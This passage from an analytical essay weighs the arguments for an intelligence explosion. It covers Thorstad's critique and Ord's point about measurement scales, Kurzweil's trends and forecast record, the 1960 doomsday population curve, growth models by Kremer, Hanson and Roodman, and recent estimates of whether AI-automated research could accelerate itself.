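The correction about effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Thorstad defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, but the eighteenfold rise is in effort per doubling. On the chip figures, the effort needed for each extra transistor fell roughly as A^−0.8, where Bostrom assumed A^−1. If the design effort also grew in proportion to A, the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^1.8 instead of A^2, and A would still reach infinity in finite time. Thorstad's answer therefore depends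 on his other correction, that more transistors do not mean proportionally more intelligence.

### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Thorstad supports this correction with a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially, while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad also notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the transistor count, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, but few people would say that they did.

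The comparison shows that transistor count is a bad measure of intelligence. The evidence from games is weaker, because it depends on the scale people use to rate players. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, which Ord points out are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. That measure gives each player a number, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their numbers. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, ignoring draws.

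Suppose a chess program starts level with a human champion and gains 400 rating points every ten years, while the champion never improves. The program's rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of beating the champion grow exponentially, from even to 10 to 1, then 100 to 1, then 1,000 to 1. Both measures describe the same games, so the conclusion that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear growth in ability depends on measuring ability by rating rather than by odds.

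Other scores have a similar problem. If a system's success rate on some task goes from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent, the gains look smaller each time, and the rate can never pass 100. But the average number of attempts per failure goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that also has no upper limit. It estimates the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ord reports that this "time horizon" has grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, in recent years, which partly answers Thorstad's challenge to name a plausible metric that shows consistent exponential gains. He also warns against reading too much into it, because a system could have an infinite time horizon, meaning perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, and still lack abilities such as learning from few examples.

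Defenders of an explosion can't use odds of winning to show that intelligence grows fast if Thorstad can't use Elo ratings to show that it grows slowly. Even "accelerating", the central word in Thorstad's definition, depends on the choice of scale, as does Chalmers's proportionality. Ord finds that singular growth is an exception, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does so at the same date. Whether growth is singular therefore doesn't depend on which of those two scales is used, and the same is true of any two scales on which unlimited growth in one implies unlimited growth in the other.

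For an argument about AI improving AI, the useful scale measures how much AI adds to research. If better software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, the research workforce has doubled, even if we never agree on whether one machine is twice as intelligent as another.

### A workforce that grows with the technology

Ord shows how much this changes the research equation. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and let C be the stock of computing power. If AI systems do all the research, the size of the workforce is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same computers. With CA in place of L, the equation becomes:

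dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, the growth exponent p rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. p is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, that is, whenever r is greater than 1. The table uses λ = 0.6 and gives the change in the percentage growth rate each time technology doubles.

| How fast ideas get harder to find | Fixed workforce | Workforce grows with the technology |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | falls by 13% | rises by 32% |
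| β = 0.6 | falls by 34% | stays the same |
| β = 1 | falls by 50% | falls by 24% |

In every row, ideas get harder to find and a fixed workforce slows down. A workforce that grows with its own discoveries speeds up in the top row, holds steady in the middle and slows down in the bottom one. Thorstad correctly observes that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement. But growth in the workforce compounds over the same rounds, so the outcome depends on which compounds faster. He also argues that replacing human researchers with AI won't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers. This is a good reason to keep β in the equation, but it doesn't affect the size of L.

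Several people have put a version of this to Thorstad. Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI, in the comments on Harris's *Summary*, cited work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showing that standard models of economic growth predict singular growth despite strongly diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most economically useful tasks and that the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that his paper never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, because a defender can always compensate by strengthening the other growth assumptions. He added that the paper was about a technological singularity and that he would leave the economic one to economists. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, saw little distinction between the two, since economists generally regard new technology as the main cause of long-run growth.

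Thorstad has a point that a bigger economy doesn't have to contain cleverer machines, and neither does the "labour explosion" that Ord's equation describes. But in his first reply he concedes that diminishing returns don't refute an explosion unless they outweigh the growth of the workforce, and his paper doesn't estimate whether they do. In the Into AI Safety interview he accepted that "there are counter models", though he said critics had more often tried to redefine the hypothesis.

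The counter-models also rest on assumptions that need support. The equation with L = CA assumes that people do none of the research and that doubling software efficiency doubles the useful staff. It also needs a value of λ for AI researchers, and figures from human laboratories may be a poor guide. A thousand copies of one system can share what they learn more easily than a thousand people can, which would raise λ. But the copies may also have the same blind spots and try the same ideas, which would lower it. With β at 0.2, as in the rough estimate for chips, growth would accelerate if λ were 0.6 for the copies and slow down if it were 0.1.

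## Extrapolation from long historical trends

Nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish for a workforce of AI researchers over many rounds of improvement, so one alternative is to look at the long historical record. If technology or the economy has been speeding up for thousands of years, whatever drives it has overcome diminishing returns many times and will probably do so again. This reasoning is inductive, so it depends on a reliable record and some reason to think that the cause of the acceleration is still at work. Kurzweil applies it to technology, and other writers apply it to population and economic output.

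### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that every evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for making the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Success also attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself increases. In 2001 he thought the pace of technical change was doubling about every ten years. If the pace kept doubling every decade, the twenty-first century would contain about 14,800 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He estimated about 20,000 years because he expected the doublings to come faster too.

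The essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Ray Kurzweil's two best-known predictions, that AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates.

Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity because he expected the computers built that year to have a billion times the power of all human brains. His curve is a double exponential, which never reaches infinity, so nothing special happens to it in 2045. A threshold of a million or a trillion times would give a different year on the same curve.

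### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a series of milestones that come closer and closer together. The first steps of life took billions of years, the new body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by AD 1000 a major change in technology took a century or two. His 2005 book plots the time between such milestones against how long ago they occurred, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that runs down toward the present.

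A chart like this can show a straight line even if nothing has accelerated, because people remember the recent past in more detail. A historian might list one milestone from 1,000 years before her own time, one from 500, one from 250 and so on. Each gap between milestones is half as long as the one before, so her chart would show change speeding up toward her own time, whether she drew it in 1500 or 2000.

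Kurzweil's chart of milestones is very weak evidence. He combined fifteen lists compiled by other people to avoid the charge of picking events that suited him, but nearly all of those people were looking back from the late twentieth century, so they probably shared the same bias. The milestones also have no common unit. Nobody knows whether the World Wide Web was as big a step as the wheel, yet the last intervals on the chart are short only if it was.

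### The price of computing

Computing is a much better test because it does have a unit of measurement. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. He found that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

He explains the pattern with a small model. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing in use, which is V multiplied by spending, N. If spending is constant, dW/dt is proportional to W and growth is exponential. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate of W rises exponentially as well, which is double-exponential growth. (The formula Kurzweil prints at the end of his derivation raises a constant to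 a power proportional to the square of time. That grows much more slowly, but his premises do imply the double exponential.)

The acceleration in this model comes from ever-growing spending on computers, so growth would fall back to an ordinary exponential once spending levelled off. The model also has no term for ideas getting harder to find, although maintaining Moore's law came to require 18 times as many researchers.

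The curve that he fitted to the 49 machines gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 11 million billion | 0.9 years |
| 2045 | 2.4 trillion trillion | 0.7 years |

The doubling time did not keep shrinking. In *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors (the chips on which most AI runs) released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, a 64-fold gain over the fifteen years, while Kurzweil's curve rises about 26,000-fold over the same period.

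He also predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in late 2022, cost $1,599, or about $940 in 2001 money. It performs about 83 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or about 660 trillion of the low-precision kind that neural networks can use. Even by the low-precision count, the card falls short by a factor of about 30, a delay of about twelve years at one doubling every 2.5 years.

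The engineer Dan Luu, who has graded the forecasts of many futurists, argues that the double exponential was a poor fit even when Kurzweil proposed it. He says the upward bend came from one very old point that Kurzweil added to a curve for silicon chips. This objection doesn't apply to the series of 49 machines, which includes many from before silicon. Luu's better objection is that Kurzweil extended the curve without asking what was causing it. Chip makers were briefly beating their own targets around 2000, and engineers widely expected this to stop because shrinking transistors would soon no longer increase speed as much as before.

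### One technology after another

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He thinks each technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. When one technology nears its plateau, researchers look harder for another, and the next S-curve begins. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

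Computing has switched to a new technology four times, which is a fair reason to expect another switch but doesn't show how fast the next technology will improve. Growth has continued, since manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers and graphics processors have kept getting cheaper for the speed they offer. But it has been slower than in the 1990s, and Kurzweil's argument requires it to be faster.

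Other technologies have reached a plateau without a successor. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airliner has flown as fast since. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, deals with such cases by limiting his law to information technologies, which need very little matter or energy for each bit they handle. In 2001 he had written that it "applies to all of technology". The narrower law is more plausible, but it can't show that progress in general is accelerating. It also risks being unfalsifiable. He calls razors "not (yet) an information technology", and if a technology counts as one only once it starts to improve exponentially, there can be no counterexamples.

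### From cheap computing to human-level AI

Kurzweil accepts that powerful hardware is necessary for human-level AI but not sufficient. His brain estimate multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He notes that even a large error would move the date by only a few years. This is true if computing power doubles every year, in which case an error by a factor of 1,000 would move the date by ten years. If computing power doubles every 2.5 years, the same error would move it by 25 years.

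Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. He predicted that researchers would scan frozen brains in thin slices, and that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of living brains. Engineers instead built today's most capable AI systems by training large neural networks on text and other data. Kurzweil had mentioned neural networks that would learn by reading, but he thought copying the brain was the most compelling route.

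So the forecast for 2029 could come true even though much of the argument for it was wrong. AI companies can spend billions on a data centre, so they don't need a brain's worth of computing to cost only $1,000. For the same reason, the abilities of actual AI systems are now much better evidence than the price curve about when human-level AI will arrive.

The step from 2029 to 2045 is weaker because Kurzweil treats the billionfold increase in computing power as an increase in intelligence. Thorstad's comparison between the number of transistors on a chip and what computers can do is direct evidence against this. If multiplying computing power by a thousand brings only a modest gain in ability, then multiplying it by a thousand three times, to reach a billion, may bring only three modest gains.

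### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made detailed forecasts for 2009 and 2019, so people can check how well his method works. He graded 147 of his 2009 forecasts himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier version in which he graded 108. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, a LessWrong forum post, the organiser split the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements and nine volunteers graded them. A second group graded them separately. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports a later exercise in which 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019.

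| Who graded | What they graded | Judged right | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first version | 108 forecasts for 2009 | 102 (89 entirely, 13 essentially) | at most 6 |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 forecasts for 2009 | 127 (115 entirely, 12 essentially) | 3, plus 17 partly right |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| Second group | the same statements | 30% | 57% |
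| 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Luu found only 7 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions right, but he used a list from Wikipedia, so his figure and Kurzweil's 86 per cent cover different sets. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu's post, also disagrees with how he judges track records.

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' comes from how generously they read his predictions. He predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009, and he counts this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. The grades also depend on how graders split up the forecasts. One volunteer marked as false the claim that long-distance travellers would be using intelligent roads, but had to mark as true the next statement, that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

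No grader had a good baseline, such as the score of an ordinary engineer making forecasts in 1999. Some of Kurzweil's successes were impressive, such as his prediction in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which Deep Blue did in 1997. But his accuracy fell from 30–42 per cent at ten years to 24 per cent at twenty, and his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 was for thirty years after the 1999 book.

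Many of the failed predictions may just have been too early. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote in 2020 that several of the software forecasts, such as live captioning and machine translation in conversation, had come true within the last few years. Human-level AI should arrive in 2039 if Kurzweil is always ten years early, or in 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999. Neither pattern is well established, and recent progress in AI is better evidence about when human-level AI will arrive than his mistakes about virtual reality are.

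### A population curve that reaches infinity in November 2026

The other long trend does have a vertical asymptote. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

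N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity. This is the growth equation with an exponent p of about 2. The growth rate is almost proportional to the population, so each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by 7 per cent.

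The authors also gave a reason for it. Most animals compete for food and space as their numbers rise, so crowding slows their growth. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect itself better against nature and grow faster. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the problem of population growth.

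| Start of year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

In early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the curve gives a world population of about 1.7 trillion, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion. The prediction had a stated margin of five and a half years either way, but moving the date to 2032 and keeping the other constants would still give about 15 billion people for 2020.

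*End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the curve, attributes the curve's failure to the model's lack of any limit on resources. Such a limit would certainly have stopped the growth eventually. So would biology, because the curve has population growing by 14 per cent a year in 2020, which would require more than half of all women of childbearing age to give birth every year. But population growth diverged from the curve long before it reached either limit. It slowed because people chose to have fewer children, especially as they became richer, moved to cities and educated their daughters, not because of famine or rising death rates. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1960s and have a little over two now.

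This failure was hard to see at first. The population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s and was below the rate the curve required by the mid-1970s. Yet Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that about twenty years later, in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was still ahead of the curve.

The date was never very certain either. The same web page lets readers change the constants, and shows that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the historical figures reasonably well. A hyperbola is nearly flat for most of its length, so the same ancient data fit curves that reach infinity at many different dates.

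### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for why growth had sped up for so long. Each person has some small chance of having a useful idea, and everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it, so a population twice as large improves its technology about twice as fast. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which let more children survive, so the population rose until people were about as poor as before. The larger population then invented things faster, so the growth rate rose with the size of the population. Ord takes the same step when he replaces the workforce L with CA, except that Kremer's extra researchers are people.

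Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. As Ord summarises the result, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time. Kremer also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas cut several regions off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with more land and people should have advanced further by the time they met again around 1500. The order was as predicted, with Eurasia and Africa having the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The comparison covers only a few regions, and they differed in much besides size, such as the animals and crops available, but it doesn't depend on guesses about world population in the Stone Age.

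Kremer's explanation also accounts for the failure of the 1960 curve. Technology still raises output, but richer people no longer have more children, so more output no longer brings more inventors.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson read a similar record differently. He modelled two million years of estimated world output as three periods of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times as fast in each new period as in the one before. If the pattern repeats, a new period might begin within a century of his paper, and output would then double in days. Hanson says the data only "weakly" suggest this, which seems right, because they contain just two transitions. On his account, steady growth today is not evidence for or against a coming jump in the growth rate.

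David Roodman, an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, returned to the single accelerating curve in 2020. He fitted world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 with a model that includes random shocks, so that a lucky or unlucky century affects later ones. The model gives a range of dates for when output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman doesn't believe this will happen, and treats the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the exhaustion of natural resources. Growth since about 1970 has also been slower than the model predicts, as Kremer's explanation implies.

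### How good are the ancient data?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined this argument in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He mainly doubts the figures for early periods, many of which are little better than guesses. Published estimates of world population range from about one million to ten million for 10,000 BC, and from about 170 million to 400 million for AD 1. Depending on which estimates you choose, the average growth rate over those ten thousand years is anywhere from 0.03 to 0.06 per cent a year. Output figures are even less reliable because they also require a guess about average income.

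The data are too poor to distinguish a smooth acceleration from long stretches of roughly steady growth with a few jumps between them. Most of the solid evidence for acceleration comes from the past few centuries, and the Industrial Revolution could have been a single change with its own causes. If so, growth rose once and then settled at a new level, and the record gives little reason to expect another rise soon.

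Garfinkel's criticism seriously weakens Roodman's date and any other forecast of a year based on a fitted curve. It weakens Kremer's mechanism less, because evidence from the isolated regions and the fact that people invent things both support it. But the mechanism doesn't give a date, and one of its steps hasn't held for about sixty years.

### AI workers in place of people

People stopped turning extra money into extra researchers when they stopped turning it into extra children, according to an essay based on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano (read on the SSC Podcast, 2019). The essay suggests that AI might repair this link, because a company that owns human-level AI can buy more computers and run more researchers on them.

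The effect on growth could be large even without any new ideas. Suppose an AI worker and its equipment cost $30,000 to buy and produce $60,000 of output a year, half of which the owner reinvests. Each worker then pays for another one every year, and if nothing wears out, output doubles annually. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double. Human workers can't multiply like this, so today a shortage of people to use machines eventually limits the return on investing in them.

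New ideas would then make the growth accelerate. In the research equation, let the number of researchers grow in step with the stock of AI workers and machines, and let output be technology multiplied by that stock. Reinvesting a fixed share of output then gives a growth exponent for the stock of

p = 1 + λ / (1 + β)

The value of p is above 1 whenever extra researchers help at all. With λ = 0.6 and β = 1, p is 1.3, although the software loop in Ord's model slows down at those values. The economy avoids this slowdown because it can also build more computers, while Ord's model holds their number fixed.

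Some inputs, such as land and certain minerals, may be impossible to increase. If they account for a fixed share of production, growth accelerates only if r, the returns to research, exceeds that share. Bloom, Jones and colleagues' figures for the American economy as a whole imply that β is about 3 if λ = 1. That makes r about a third, so growth would accelerate if fixed inputs accounted for less than a third of production. But their share could rise as everything else became abundant, and any task that only people could do would also count as a fixed input.

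Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the most careful assessment of this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, and find three reasons to think it could. AI workers would restore the increasing returns that falling birth rates ended, their number could grow very quickly, and automating many jobs within a short time would itself cause a surge in output. They also consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and judge that most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. The questions they leave open include regulation and physical bottlenecks.

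Later work by economists has not settled the matter. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. He assumed that firms would profitably automate only about 5 per cent of the economy's tasks in that time, while Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would follow if AI could do nearly all of them. Both could be right given their own assumptions. They disagree mostly about how much work AI will be able to take over and how soon, and two thousand years of population figures provide no evidence on either question.

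## The argument from AI that does AI research

Explosive growth in the economy would require AI that can do most of the world's jobs. Explosive growth in AI might require it to do only one of them, AI research. This is the strongest current argument for an intelligence explosion, because companies already hand part of that research to AI, and people can try to measure the quantities on which the conclusion depends. In steps, it runs:

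1. AI will be able to do all the work of AI researchers.
2. The size of the research workforce will then depend on how many copies of the AI the available computers can run.
3. Research makes AI more efficient, so the same computers will run more copies.
4. The growing workforce will improve AI faster than new ideas get harder to find.
5. This will go on for long enough to fit years of progress into months.

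It is hard to dispute that people can copy software or that AI has kept getting more efficient. The doubtful claims are that AI can take over all of the research, and that a growing AI workforce can offset diminishing returns for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

Chan and colleagues focus on software, in which they include algorithms, training data and research methods. A company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, but it can't use a better chip design until factories produce the chips. They find a "coherent pathway" by which software alone could lead to an explosion, though Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they consider it far from certain.

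### When the workforce outruns diminishing returns

If AI supplies all the research labour, the workforce L equals computing power C times efficiency A. With C fixed, the research equation gives a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates exactly when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, which is a different quantity. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, r as defined here is 3 and p is 1.4.

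The step L = C × A is clearest when A measures how efficiently an AI system runs. If each copy needs half as much computing power, twice as many copies fit on the same machines. But most of the data are about training efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. Better training gives a company a cleverer model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, and call this assumption "potentially questionable".

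The workforce would be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models produce) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow that this figure could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. OpenAI and its rivals now employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power than today's, and a company that used all this capacity for research would have none left for its customers.

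### Estimates of the returns to AI research

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software. Their estimates fell on both sides of 1, with computer chess somewhat below it. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI systems doing research could overcome diminishing returns. Neither paper suggests that a fixed number of researchers could keep progress accelerating.

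Chan and colleagues rely mainly on a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last excludes values below 1, so the data favour acceleration but are compatible with progress that fades.

Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Software progress now doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that, from this starting point, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

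Efficiency would double about 8.5 times before reaching the tenfold pace, which is a little over three years of progress at today's pace. So even on these figures, most of the acceleration comes at the end. About two months after the tenfold pace, the same equation reaches infinity, which is a good reason not to trust it that far. The paper notes that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few per cent a year.

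The average λ is also suspiciously high. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way, but a λ of 1.4 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. The ratio r decides whether growth accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on λ − β. If r stays the same and λ is 0.6, β has to be about 0.43, and the tenfold pace arrives after about three years instead of a year and a half. The three-year figure comes from repeating Chan and colleagues' calculation with the lower λ and is not in their paper. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones.

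The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who published papers in an area, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. They also had to use data from years when computing power was growing quickly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may be due to greater computing power. In that case, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. The true value could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, and because a cleverer researcher may achieve more than any number of mediocre ones.

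In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden dealt with this uncertainty by running many simulations that varied the size of the initial jump in speed, the returns to research, and the distance between current software and the best possible software. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates are partly judgements, since nobody has data on how good software can get. But the three-year outcome seems a more reasonable central case than growth that accelerates toward infinity, and it would still be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition.

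Software research and other kinds of research can speed each other up, so together they may accelerate even if none would alone. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general condition for this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8 per cent and hardware progress by 0.3 per cent, and that a 1 per cent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.8 per cent and software progress by 0.3 per cent. Neither could sustain acceleration by itself, because 0.8 is below 1. But when both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, so the pair accelerates. For larger networks, the condition is that the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects exceeds 1. An estimate of r slightly below 1 for software therefore doesn't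 rule out an explosion, though one that depends on hardware would probably be slower to start.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Everything so far assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people and AI work together. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

returns to research × e × 6.5 > 1

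One way to measure the returns to research is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Assuming efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the returns are 1.

The second number, e, is the proportional increase in research effort that a company gets from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates this index from models' scores on many tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

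The last number converts efficiency into ability. Multiplying efficiency by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points to the index, so each doubling adds about 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues took this figure from how models' scores rise with training computation, and they assume that better algorithms raise scores in the same way.

With returns of 1, the condition holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. At that value, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort, just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. So Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

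There are almost no direct measurements of e. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies at that time found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

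This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. In another 2026 estimate that they cite, Anson Ho has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table applies their formula to both rates, keeping the growth of research effort at threefold a year. The results were calculated for this report and do not appear in their paper.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Value of e needed | Product if AI doubled productivity over 16 points | Product if AI quadrupled it |
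|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |

A product above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. This occurs only in the bottom right corner, where efficiency grows tenfold and staff are right about their fourfold gain. If the true gain is twofold, the product does not exceed 1 at either growth rate.

Even the bottom right corner is doubtful, because research effort probably hasn't kept growing at three times a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort was growing 3.7 times a year instead of three, the product would fall back to 1. If efficiency grew tenfold because effort did, the returns to research are still 1 and the threshold still 15 per cent. Faster progress is evidence of a stronger feedback loop only if it outpaces the growth in research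 effort.

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the current value of e may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues expect e to rise, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Their calculation is good evidence that the loop was too weak on average in 2025 and early 2026, but it provides little evidence about 2027.

### What AI already does in AI companies

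Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and no outsider has replicated them.

Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much this increased research output overall. Coding is only part of the job, so the gain must be less than eightfold. In a simple model where coding accounts for a third of a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output. Kwa (2026) found that every standard model he tried implied more than a twofold gain. He assumed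 that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI can easily write ten lines where a person would write five. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

OpenAI published figures on completed tasks in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), its agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions without step-by-step instructions) improved as follows:

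| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would explain part of the rise. Agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. The average researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days of labour every calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, so research effort at OpenAI is clearly growing faster than before.

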